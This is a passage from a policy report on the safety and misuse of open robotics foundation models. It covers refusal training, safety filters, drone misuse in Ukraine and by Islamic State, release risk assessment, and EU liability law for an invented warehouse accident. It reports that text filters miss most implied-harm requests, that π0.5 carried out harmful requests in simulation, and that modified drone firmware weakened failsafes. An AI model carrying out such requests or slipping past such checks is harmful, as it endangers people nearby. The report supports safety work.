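This is evidence that robot training weakens a signal that a model could use to refuse requests, but it doesn't compare how often the model refuses before and after training. That comparison might reveal little for π0.5 anyway, because PaliGemma, the model it was built on, is a base for further training rather than a chat assistant and may rarely have refused requests to begin with.

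A robot model can learn to avoid harmful tasks if its training includes them. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired safe tasks with dangerous ones that needed nearly the same movements. They fine-tuned π0 on safe demonstrations only and ran it on a real robot arm, using harmless substitutes for the hazards and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. The model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

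Adding an equal number of examples in which the arm starts toward a dangerous task and returns to a safe position reduced dangerous completions to 0.4%, while safe ones stayed about the same, at 47.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions looked very similar. An integrator who fine-tunes such a model again should retest it, in case the new training weakens this safeguard.

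Low completion rates can make a model look safer than it is. In simulation, π0 trained only on safe tasks completed 33% of the dangerous ones but reached the point of imminent harm in 61%. Many of the remaining attempts failed because the model was clumsy, so a more skilled version could be more dangerous.

### Checks outside the model

A separate program can screen instructions before they reach the robot. Karne and Balaji tried three text filters designed for chatbots. The filters caught 92% to 98% of the blunt requests but at most 6% of those that only implied harm, while human readers recognised 82% of the implied requests. Most of the filters could catch enough implied requests to stop at least half of the harmful runs only if they also blocked about 10% of harmless instructions.

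A checker that also receives camera images can do better. Chen and colleagues tested one that detected every electrical, fire and privacy danger, but none of the dangers to property, such as throwing away something valuable. Averaged across seven categories, it caught 77% of dangerous tasks and stopped 10% of safe ones. In the fire category, it stopped a third of the safe tasks, which would be hard to tolerate in a kitchen.

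A controller can limit a robot's speed and force without interpreting the request. An arm limited to 25 cm per second could travel 62.5 cm if the model carries out 2.5 seconds of movement before processing new images, but only 12.5 cm if it processes new images every half second. The speed limit makes a collision less severe, and more frequent images give the model more chance to avoid one. Neither would stop a harmful task that the robot carries out gently, as with the mug of hot coffee.

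### What developers can document and integrators have to test

Published information about open models is uneven. Wang and colleagues recorded how hard each model was to set up and whether their tests faithfully followed an established public procedure. The table compares three of the releases, and its last row gives the lowest score from LIBERO-Plus.

| | π0.5 (openpi) | GR00T N1.7 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
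|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the public procedure | Yes | Yes | Not yet verified |
| Effort to set up | Medium to high | High | High |
| Memory used in the tests | About 14 GB | About 8 GB | About 10 GB |
| Weakest condition | Camera view, 70.6% | Arm's starting pose, 38.4% | Camera view, 40.2% |

The last row is probably the most useful for an integrator. Someone who knows that GR00T N1.7 is sensitive to the arm's starting pose can make the robot return to the same pose before every task. A general warning that a model may not work, like the one Physical Intelligence gave with π0, doesn't help a builder decide what to test.

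A good model card, the document that describes a model and its limits, would list the robots and camera positions in the training data and report success rates with and without common changes in conditions. It would also recommend how many actions a robot should carry out between camera images and state whether anyone had tested the model on harmful requests.

Developers also need a way to announce faults they discover later. CIRCL's security notice *CVE-2025-23296* (2025) is a good example for code because it gives the exact change that users of GR00T N1 need. A notice about weights could similarly list the affected checkpoints and the conditions in which they fail. Builders would then have to record which checkpoint they started from, since a fine-tuned copy may have a different name.

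Only the integrator can test the finished robot in the room where people will work. The experiments above suggest some inexpensive tests: moving the camera slightly, putting objects where nobody recorded demonstrations, giving instructions in the workers' own words, and taking the target away to see what the arm does.

Rare collisions take many attempts to find. If a robot completes 300 attempts without a collision, its true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. At 200 tasks a day, that would average two collisions a day. Wang and colleagues warn against using scores like theirs to justify running a robot unsupervised, because the tests don't measure how hard a robot hits something or how close people are.

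## Drones in Ukraine and the Middle East: what is known about misuse of open robotics

People can also use robots to harm others deliberately. There is little direct evidence of this with robotics foundation models, so the best guide is the recent history of drones. Soldiers and armed groups have built armed drones from civilian hardware and, in some cases, free software. Cheap hardware seems to have mattered most, but open software helped both sides in Ukraine adapt their drones quickly.

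### Free flight software in Ukraine

In July 2022, a Ukrainian soldier attached a munition to a racing drone bought online and flew it into a hut with Russian soldiers inside. Euromaidan Press (2024) traces the war's use of first-person-view (FPV) drones to this attack. FPV pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.

In *Drones*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Tollast (2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine went from using tens of thousands of drones a month in 2022 to hundreds of thousands in 2024. Ukraine aimed to buy 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, or about 12,000 a day.

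Most drones on both sides run open software that hobbyists use, according to *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, an article by a Swedish master sergeant published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. One program, Betaflight, runs on the flight controller, the small computer that controls the motors and sensors. Another, ELRS, handles the radio link to the pilot.

Anyone can change the ELRS code. The standard version uses only frequencies that peacetime rules allow, which makes it easier to jam. In 2024 a Russian group began releasing its own version, which offered many more frequencies and made it harder for Ukrainian forces to fake the pilot's signal and switch off the motors. The group sometimes updated its software every two weeks, apparently with advice from troops. At least 25 modified versions now exist, not counting Ukrainian ones.

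Because the software was open, the group was also able to weaken a safety feature. A drone that loses its signal normally stops its motors within seconds. The Russian version waited longer and ignored commands to switch off the motors in the air, so even its own pilots couldn't stop them, and some people were injured.

The enormous number of drones is due more to cheap hardware than to free software. Some cost a few hundred dollars, and Chinese companies supply about 80% of the world market for drones of this type and their parts. Tollast found that certain components cost up to ten times as much from suppliers outside China.

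With open software, small workshops did not have to write their own flight code. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* lists ten open projects with 28,235 contributors and values their software at $889 million. Ukraine used one such program, ArduPilot, in its 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases hundreds of miles from its border. Its creator, Chris Anderson, commented, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

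### Military use and misuse

Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, so it would be odd to call its drones a misuse of robotics just because Betaflight's developers intended it for racing. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argue that military use isn't necessarily harmful, but that roboticists should know that others may use their work in ways they never intended.

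Governments can also misuse drones. European Security & Defence (2025) reports that the Syrian regime, with help from Russian advisers, used FPV drones against opposition forces and their civilian supporters. Whether an attack is legitimate depends on its target and purpose, which the developers of open software do not control.

### Islamic State's shop-bought drones

Islamic State is a clearer case of misuse. *Étude comparative de l'usage des drones par des groupes armés non étatiques* (Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault, 2023), a study of five armed groups in the Middle East, found 338 reports of Islamic State using drones between September 2016 and February 2018, including 262 of offensive use.

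The Islamic State bought most of its drones, preferring those from the Chinese company DJI, and added simple parts that let them drop small explosives. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traced purchases to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. At its peak in spring 2017, the group carried out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month. Military officials believed that these attacks had killed more than a dozen people in total. The attacks injured many more.

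Righetti and Boulanin add that Islamic State used open software such as QGroundControl, which plans and controls flights from the ground. But Rassler attributes the success of the group's drone programme mainly to simple modifications, a global supply chain and centralised manufacturing. Shop-bought drones come with their makers' flight software, so the group could probably have done much the same without open software.

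GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that most cheap drones and open flight software don't require specialist training. But arming drones and keeping a fleet in service are much harder than flying one. Islamic State controlled territory where it could train pilots and run workshops. Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault found no evidence that the group's propaganda had led to successful drone attacks outside Iraq and Syria, and suggest that a lack of technical knowledge, time and space may explain this.

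That barrier may be getting lower. Violent extremist plots involving drones rose sharply over five years, according to *The ungoverned sky*, a paper by Paterson and Khalil (2026) for Australia's Lowy Institute. The paper lists 3D printing, open design files and AI-assisted navigation among the technologies that make such plots easier.

### What makes a release easy to misuse

Righetti and Boulanin propose judging the likelihood of misuse by how mature the work is, how its developers release it and how much skill it takes to reuse. A theoretical paper on controlling swarms of robots would take a lot of work to turn into a weapon, while tested flight software with good instructions would take very little. They also consider research on swarms more open to misuse than research on surgical robots.

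They then ask who or what could be harmed, whether the harm would happen once in one place or repeatedly, and whether it would follow directly from the misuse. An open surgical robot could injure a patient, but drone software can cause harm on a much larger scale.

General robot models are becoming more "misuse-ready", in their words, because models that work with many robots and sensors need less engineering for each new purpose. Results from *π0.7* and GR00T 2 support the claim about engineering, since both models could do some new tasks with few or no demonstrations. The same ability makes a model more useful to both care homes and attackers.

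### One release in the risk matrix

Righetti and Boulanin illustrate risk rating with a simple matrix. An assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies the two numbers. For example, someone assessing the release of π0.5's weights might rate the risk that a user will fine-tune the model to make a household robot attack a person.

An assessor could reasonably score likelihood as 1, because the attacker needs a robot, demonstrations and considerable skill, and has easier ways to hurt someone. The score could also be 2, because the weights are free, the instructions are good and other companies have adapted the model to run on cheaper computers. Severity could be 2 if the assessor expects an injury, or 3 if a death seems plausible.

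| Likelihood | Severity | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Low |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Medium in the matrix, low in its caption |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | High in the matrix, both medium and high in its caption |

A low rating may require no action, while a high one calls for drastically reducing the risk or avoiding it. Two careful people could therefore look at the same facts and disagree about whether to publish the model. The inconsistent labels make this disagreement worse, but correcting them would not remove it.

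The scores also hide large differences, because a chance of one in a hundred and a chance of one in a million could both be rated "low" likelihood and count as 1. Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that weighing risks against benefits is partly subjective, and recommend involving people with different views and explaining the conclusions openly. The matrix is probably most useful for finding out where those people disagree.

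### What a household model adds for an attacker

The matrix rates each release on its own, but marginal risk depends on what an attacker could already do without the release. An attacker's main alternatives to a model that handles objects around the house are steering a robot by remote control, using a drone, and programming a robot to repeat fixed movements.

| Existing method | What it already offers | What the model could add |
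|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person who can deal with surprises | Less need for a constant connection, and one person in charge of several robots |
| Drone | Speed, range and a low price | Opening doors and handling objects indoors |
| Fixed program | Reliable repetition | Coping with objects that have moved |

At present these additions are of little use to most attackers because the models fail so often. Suppose a burglar wants a robot to complete five steps in a stranger's house. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes all five in 33% of attempts. A person steering the same robot with 95% success at each step would complete all five in 77%. A robot that gets stuck would also leave the police with evidence.

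The ability to operate without a radio link is valuable in Ukraine because both sides jam each other's signals, but a suburban burglar rarely faces jamming and so has less need for it. Price is another obstacle, since a $40,000 programmable humanoid costs as much as 100 drones at $400 each.

The additional risk could be larger if an attacker takes over robots that are already in people's homes, because the attacker then doesn't have to buy the hardware or get it inside. The flaws in Unitree's set-up system would have let an attack spread from one robot to others nearby. Steering many robots by hand is impractical, but a capable model might let one attacker direct them all with the same written instruction.

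Keeping the weights private would do little to prevent this, because an intruder could just as easily use a closed model already installed on the robot. Publishing another household model therefore seems to add little risk for now, but the risk from having capable, poorly secured robots in many homes could become considerable. Both judgments would need revising if models became much more reliable.

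### Where there is evidence of misuse

The evidence gets much thinner as the technology gets closer to robotics foundation models:

| Technology | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Commercial drones | Hundreds of reported attacks by Islamic State, and extremist plots elsewhere |
| Open flight software | Very wide military use in Ukraine, and some use by Islamic State |
| Walking robots | Videos of people arming commercial models |
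| Open language models | Reported use by the American and Chinese militaries |
| Robotics foundation models | Laboratory tests, but no known case of deliberate harm by early December 2026 |

Laboratory tests show that misuse is possible. For example, π0.5 carried out harmful requests in a simulated kitchen almost as often as harmless ones. Righetti and Boulanin also cite research on breaking the safeguards of robots controlled by language models. But their real-world cases involve drones, flight software and language models, and they treat robotics foundation models as a growing risk.

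The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because few people yet have a robot that could do serious harm with one of these models, and a developer can't see what people do with downloaded weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of general AI models as evidence of safety.

The timing of earlier misuse is also a reason for caution. Islamic State published footage from a commercial drone in August 2014 but first killed people with an explosive drone more than two years later, in October 2016. OpenVLA, one of the first capable free robot models, has been available for about two and a half years. Righetti and Boulanin propose that a professional body keep a systematic record of real cases, which would make any change easier to notice.

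### Limits on access and functions

Righetti and Boulanin list several ways to reduce risk without keeping everything secret. One is staged release, in which developers publish parts of their work gradually and watch for misuse before releasing more. This gives them time to find problems before they publish the weights. Runway's private tests of Praxis-1 were a similar step. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

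Controlled access means checking who users are and what they intend to do. Companies that make synthetic genes already do this. Islamic State's purchases suggest that checking hardware buyers could help too. Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault cite Rassler's finding that even basic questions could have kept legitimate companies from supplying the group. The checks would have to detect front companies, because two brothers bought drone parts for Islamic State through ordinary-looking technology businesses, several of them registered in Britain.

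Limiting a product's functions has a poor record of preventing misuse when users control the software or the device. DJI took steps to prevent violent use of its drones, but Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault found that people with minimal technical skill could get around those measures. The frequency limits in ELRS didn't last either. Users of π0.5 can likewise supply the subtask prediction missing from its release.

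Use restrictions are more useful to a company that sells robots than to one that gives away model weights, because the seller can refuse updates or further sales to a customer who breaks the rules.

### The pledge not to arm robots

On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree jointly pledged that "We will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" (quoted in Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized*, 2022). They also pledged not to weaponize their software or support others in weaponizing the robots or software.

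The Robot Report describes videos from before the pledge in which people had turned some of these companies' robots into weapons. The signatories argued that arming widely available robots that can reach places where people live and work creates new risks (Fortune, 2022). They made an exception for existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement (Liarokapis, *Not Weaponizing Robots*, 2022).

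There is no clear public evidence that any signatory of the pledge has since armed its own robots, and Boston Dynamics still forbids customers to arm the robots it sells them. But the pledge did not stop the trade in armed robots. Ghost Robotics did not sign, and arms makers have fitted guns to its robot dogs. By December 2022, a Chinese company had shown a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be dropped into place by a drone.

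It is hard to check whether all six companies have kept their pledge because they did not appoint anyone to inspect them. The Pentagon's listing of Unitree over suspected links to the Chinese military raises the question of whether Unitree has kept its pledge, but it doesn't show that Unitree armed a robot or helped a customer do so.

Another limit of the pledge is that a company can keep it completely while other people use its code for weapons. Open Robotics was known for ROS, free software that runs many kinds of robots, and Righetti and Boulanin point out that a version called ROS-M now supports the development of military robots. This is not a breach, because publishing free software doesn't amount to helping someone arm a robot.

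### A roadmap without general secrecy

Righetti and Boulanin want robotics to develop its own rules, as biology has done. Two preprint servers for biology and medicine already screen papers for dangerous material before posting them, while robotics has no equivalent. Their roadmap has four parts:

- Universities would teach students about misuse and security in ordinary robotics courses.
- Funders, journals and conferences would reward risk assessments or, for high-risk work, require them.
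- Professional bodies would sort research into risk levels, with screening or identity checks for the most dangerous material.
- Roboticists would agree on uses that they consider unacceptable.

The last part will be difficult because governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still disagree about what to prohibit, although they agreed on some general principles in 2019. Righetti and Boulanin warn that laboratories, companies or governments might abuse the third part by using screening as an excuse to keep their research private.

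They argue firmly that "indiscriminately closing research and innovation would be a very damaging response". Open work lets researchers check each other's results, lowers the cost of entering the field and speeds up the development of reliable robots. The drone cases support their caution about closing research. Closing Betaflight would not have stopped Islamic State from buying finished drones, and it would have deprived Ukraine's defenders of a useful tool.

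Restrictions on models could also miss the ones that people misuse. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of AI-generated sexual images of children. People made these images with models that took relatively little computing power to train, so licensing only the largest models would not have helped. Because most robot models are also small, a rule based on computing power would probably miss them too.

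Stanford HAI suggests that it is sometimes better to act closer to the point where harm occurs. For robots, this could mean requiring sellers to check who is buying the most dangerous machines and requiring makers to fix security flaws. The American import ban also applies to hardware, but it doesn't involve checking buyers.

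## An injury in a European warehouse: who must answer

Robots will probably hurt more people by accident than through deliberate misuse. In the European Union, four laws determine most of the responsibilities that the companies behind a robot have for such accidents. The Product Liability Directive covers compensation after an injury. The Machinery Regulation, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act mainly cover what companies must do beforehand.

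The accident below is invented, but the weaknesses that cause it are real ones.

### The accident

In January 2027 a start-up publishes the weights of a robot model under an open-source licence. The download is free, but the start-up sells support for the model. An integrator with 12 employees downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on 20 hours of demonstrations and runs them on an arm bought from a large robot maker. The integrator adds a gripper and an overhead camera, but no sensor that stops the arm when someone reaches in. In April it sells the installation to a warehouse.

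One evening in June, a cleaner knocks the camera. The next morning Ana, who packs orders beside the arm, leans over to straighten a box. The arm reaches for where the box stood in most of the demonstrations and crushes her hand against the table. Her treatment, lost income and pain come to €80,000.

### Which laws apply in June 2027

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
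| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | From 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The liability directive's adopted text gives only a period of 24 months, which ends on 9 December 2026 according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A correction moved the machinery regulation's starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Manufacturers must use the old machinery rules until the day before, with no period in which they can choose between old and new, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from DGUV, Germany's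 accident insurers. The AI Act dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready.

The new liability and machinery rules therefore apply to Ana's accident, but it happens more than a year before the specific requirements for AI in machinery are due.

The start-up published its weights after 9 December 2026, so the new directive can apply to them. But π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and Praxis-1 came out earlier, and the 1985 directive still governs products from before that date. It was never clear how far the 1985 directive covered software. If the integrator had used π0.5, it would be liable for its new installation under the new directive, while Physical Intelligence might be liable for the weights only under the old one. Courts would have to decide whether a file that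 people keep downloading reaches the market once or with each download. NVIDIA planned to publish GR00T 2's weights in December 2026, so a few days could determine which directive covers them.

### Who has to compensate Ana

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer even if nobody was careless. The product must be defective, meaning it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

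Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information is not a product, and the preamble gives e-books and source code as examples of information. Weights are a borderline case because they are a file of learned numbers that does nothing until other code runs it. A court would probably treat weights published with working code as software, but no court has decided this under the new directive.

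The integrator is the most exposed to liability because it made the finished installation and is liable for a defect anywhere in it, including in parts from other companies. The start-up is also liable if its weights were defective and made the installation defective. The arm's maker is probably not liable, because the arm correctly carried out the commands it received. The warehouse did not make the robot, and its responsibility as Ana's employer depends on national law.

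If both the integrator and the start-up are liable, Ana can claim the full €80,000 from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. The start-up's licence cannot reduce her claim, because the directive does not let companies limit their liability to an injured person by contract.

The directive covers Ana's treatment and lost income, and her pain if national law allows compensation for it. It also covers a broken phone she uses privately, but not the warehouse's damaged stock, because the directive excludes property used only for business. In some countries a public insurer may pay Ana first. An insurer that takes over her claim can then sue the manufacturers.

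### Whether fine-tuning shifts the responsibility

The start-up could argue that the weights in the robot are no longer its product. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then supplies it becomes the manufacturer of the modified version.

Whether a change is substantial depends first on the safety rules for that kind of product. If those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger.

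A developer that publishes a model for fine-tuning can hardly deny that it foresaw fine-tuning. Training the model to pack boxes may therefore not be a substantial modification, even though it changes the weights. Training it to shave people might be, if the developer never considered such a use. Courts have not yet decided what counts as a substantial modification of an AI model. Their answer will make little difference to Ana's claim against the integrator, which is the manufacturer of the installation either way, but it could determine whether the start-up has to pay.

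### What Ana has to prove

Ana has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. The last two would be very hard for an outsider to prove about a network with billions of weights, so the directive helps her in several ways:

- Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies she is suing to disclose relevant records, such as the demonstrations, test results and camera images. If a company doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective.
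- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
- If the case is still too technically difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works.

The companies can try to disprove each presumption. It's unclear how courts will apply the rule on obvious malfunctions to robots. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, which is never supposed to happen, but a robot arm that reaches for a table is doing roughly what its owner bought it to do.

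Because the weights are open, Ana's expert can test whether the weakness came from the start-up's model or the integrator's fine-tuning. The expert can run the installation with the camera in its old and new positions, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the start-up's original weights on more varied demonstrations and repeat the test. If the arm still reaches for the wrong place, the weakness was probably in the original weights. If it reaches correctly, the integrator's narrow demonstrations are the more likely cause. Either result is plausible, since several published models perform poorly when the camera is moved, and narrow fine-tuning can make a model worse at handling moved objects.

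### How the companies could defend themselves

The integrator might blame the cleaner, but an outsider's contribution to an accident doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The integrator might also blame Ana for reaching in. A court can reduce her compensation if she was at fault, but manufacturers are expected to allow for ordinary lapses of attention.

Manufacturers can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence would be weak here because Fei and colleagues published their results on moved cameras in 2025, and it does not matter whether the integrator had read them.

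The start-up has better arguments against liability. A component maker is not liable if the defect is due to the finished product's design, and the integrator chose to rely on one camera without a sensor to protect workers' hands. The start-up could also show that the defect probably did not exist when it published the weights.

A general warning like the one that came with π0 would not make a defective product safe. But courts consider a product's instructions when deciding how much safety people can expect. The start-up would have a stronger case if it had warned integrators that the model fails when a camera moves and told them to add a separate safety sensor.

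The integrator would very probably have to pay. The start-up's liability is much less certain, because nobody yet knows how safe a court will expect a general model to be when its developer intends others to finish the training.

### What the integrator had to do before the sale

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on machinery* (2023) places most of the duties that apply before an accident on whoever makes the complete machine. A robot arm without a gripper or a task is usually "partly completed machinery", because it can't do a specific job by itself. The integrator completes it and so becomes the manufacturer.

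As the manufacturer, the integrator must assess the risks, prepare technical documentation, carry out the required conformity assessment and put the CE mark on the machine. The risk assessment must cover how the parts affect each other, any software updates the integrator already plans, and risks from behaviour that is meant to change over time.

A serious assessment of this installation would cover what the arm does when the camera moves, when a box is missing and when a hand is where the box should be. An afternoon of tests might have revealed the problem. If the integrator broke a requirement meant to prevent crushed hands, Ana could also rely on that breach to have the installation presumed defective.

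### When changing a machine makes someone its manufacturer

Suppose the integrator had instead bought a complete packing robot and replaced its fixed program with the downloaded model. The Machinery Regulation treats a change made after the sale as a substantial modification if all of these are true:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
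- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The new model probably increases the risk, since the arm no longer repeats a known path. But if the robot already works behind a locked fence, it may need no new protection, and the change might not count as substantial. The regulation's preamble also describes a broader rule, under which a company in the supply chain takes on the manufacturer's duties if its changes might affect compliance. Courts may have to decide how the two rules apply together to software.

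The warehouse could also become a manufacturer. If its engineer later fine-tuned the model to handle glass bottles, the same test would apply to that change. A warehouse that built the whole robot for its own use would have the manufacturer's duties from the start, even though it never sold the robot.

### Safety systems that learn

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. This depends on the software having a protective purpose, so the requirement can apply to a neural network that detects people and slows the robot's arm, but not to the model that packs boxes.

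The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. The regulation's preamble excludes software that is incapable of learning and only carries out programmed functions. A typical person detector learns from examples during training, but its weights stay fixed once it is installed. One can argue that it is self-evolving because it learned, or that it isn't because it no longer changes. No court has settled this, and a cautious integrator would avoid the problem by using a conventional laser scanner or a detector that has already passed an independent assessment.

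In the *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked to delay the assessment of these AI systems by at least 24 months. IBF's list of amendments up to 27 July 2026 contains no such delay, so the assessment is due to become compulsory in January 2027.

### How the AI Act treats the robot

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include any AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment.

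The July 2026 amendments define a safety component as one that is meant to reduce a danger or one whose failure endangers people. Ana's accident shows that the packing model can fit the second description. But the installation probably doesn't need an independent assessment, because the only AI in it has no protective function. If so, the model could be a safety component without being high-risk. Adding a neural network to protect Ana could subject the installation to stricter rules, which is an unfortunate incentive to leave her unprotected. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification around the time of the amendments, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and final guidelines may clarify some of this.

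The amendments also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the regulation has no agreed European standards for AI yet, but that its general safety requirements apply in full. An integrator in 2027 therefore has to make a robot safe without a detailed official standard to follow.

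Integrators of warehouse robots also lack a right to information that the AI Act gives some other companies. Under Article 25, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes responsible for it. The original provider then has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it clearly said that its system was not for high-risk use. These duties can apply to a robot that is a medical device. They do not apply directly to machinery, and Article 25 is not among the provisions the Commission has to copy into the Machinery Regulation. The warehouse integrator therefore has to document the machine, even though the supplier of its most important component has no matching duty to explain that component.

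### Whether a robot model is general-purpose AI

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. As a rough test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A model that meets this test may still not count as general-purpose if it is only good at a narrow task.

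A model that outputs only movements fails this test, however large it is. The full version of π0.5 also writes subtasks as text, and world action models predict video, so both are harder to classify. The backbone may count as a general-purpose model by itself. If it does, its developer has duties even if the robot model's developer has none.

An integrator who fine-tunes a model is very unlikely to take on these duties. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned it in at most 15 hours on one chip, while its main robot training took about 21,500 chip-hours. The fine-tuning therefore used about 0.07% as much computing as the main training, and the share would be even smaller if the backbone's training were included.

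### What the open-source exemptions cover

The four laws treat open-source releases differently, so a developer can be exempt under one and not under another.

The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software given away at no charge can still be covered, because a company may give products away as part of its business. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

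The AI Act mostly exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency rules. Developers of free and open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare most of the technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A research-only licence, like those on the early GR00T weights, does not qualify as open source. Article 25 also exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

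**Machinery Regulation.** The packing model is neither a machine nor a safety component, so its publisher needs no exemption.

The **Cyber Resilience Act** excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and has lighter duties for "stewards", such as foundations that support open software for business use. A company that builds free software into a commercial product has to check that software and deal with its security flaws. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 22 CRA*, someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part. *Substantial modification* explains that a change to the product's intended purpose can count as a substantial modification.

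The security rules would matter if an attacker had moved the arm by exploiting a flaw like the one in LeRobot. The main duties in the Cyber Resilience Act would not yet apply to an accident in June 2027, but the integrator would still be liable to Ana if poor security made the installation defective, and could not reduce her compensation by blaming the attacker.

### If a university had published the weights

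A university that puts weights on a public website and sells nothing connected with them is probably exempt from the Product Liability Directive. Ana could still claim full compensation from the integrator, even if the defect was in the weights. But the integrator could not use the directive to recover any of it from the university.

The boundary between commercial and non-commercial release is less clear when a company helps fund the work, as the Toyota Research Institute did with OpenVLA. Under the preamble, a release is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for most purposes. Products supplied in a sponsoring campaign also count as commercial, but the preamble doesn't specify whether this includes university research funded by a company. Courts would have to decide when a sponsor's business interest is enough to make a release commercial.

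The exemption also affects what evidence Ana can obtain. The directive's disclosure rules cover only the companies she is suing, so she would need national law to obtain the university's private records. This matters less if the university made a fully open release, because her expert could download the training data.

### If a hardware seller had given the weights away

Suppose the publisher is a chip company like NVIDIA, which gives away model weights partly to sell the computers that run them. Its strongest argument for being exempt is that it charges nothing for the model and that the exemption exists to encourage open research. But the directive covers products that companies supply free in the course of business, such as those given away in a sponsorship campaign.

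I would expect the chip company to lose this argument, especially if its model officially supports only its own hardware.

The licence could matter too, since software with restrictions on its use may not count as free and open-source. No court has ruled on such a case.

If the release is commercial, the chip company is in the same position as the start-up but has far more money, so Ana would have good reason to sue it even if her case against the integrator is easier. A licence that requires users to cover the company's losses, as NVIDIA's do, could then make the integrator reimburse the company. The directive expressly allows an integrator to agree not to recover compensation from a small software maker. It has no such provision for large companies, so the effect of NVIDIA's clause would depend on national law.

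### If the model had run through an API

A company that sells access to a model, as Physical Intelligence does, can't use the open-source exemption. Its model is a product even though the customer never receives the weights.

Suppose the provider replaces the model with a new version that causes the accident. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software still under its control, including updates. The provider can't use this defence because it made the update, and the integrator probably can't either if it agreed to receive updates.

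The internet company is not liable under the directive for a lost connection, because the directive does not treat internet access as part of the robot. But a robot that becomes dangerous when its connection fails may be defective, and the integrator would then be liable.

The provider probably has records of what the robot's camera showed and which movements the model returned, and a court can order it to disclose them. But Ana's expert can't rerun the old model unless the provider kept a copy, so an integrator would be wise to require in its contract that the provider keep one.

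If the provider is outside the EU, Ana can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. It's unclear who, if anyone, imports a model that stays on a computer in California.

### Who owes what

| Party | Before the accident | After the accident | Not settled by courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Assesses the risks, documents the installation and applies the CE mark | Pays for defects anywhere in the installation | Whether a person detector with fixed weights is "self-evolving" |
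| Start-up selling support | Has AI Act duties if the model is general-purpose | Pays with the integrator if the weights were defective | Whether weights are software, and how fine-tuning affects liability |
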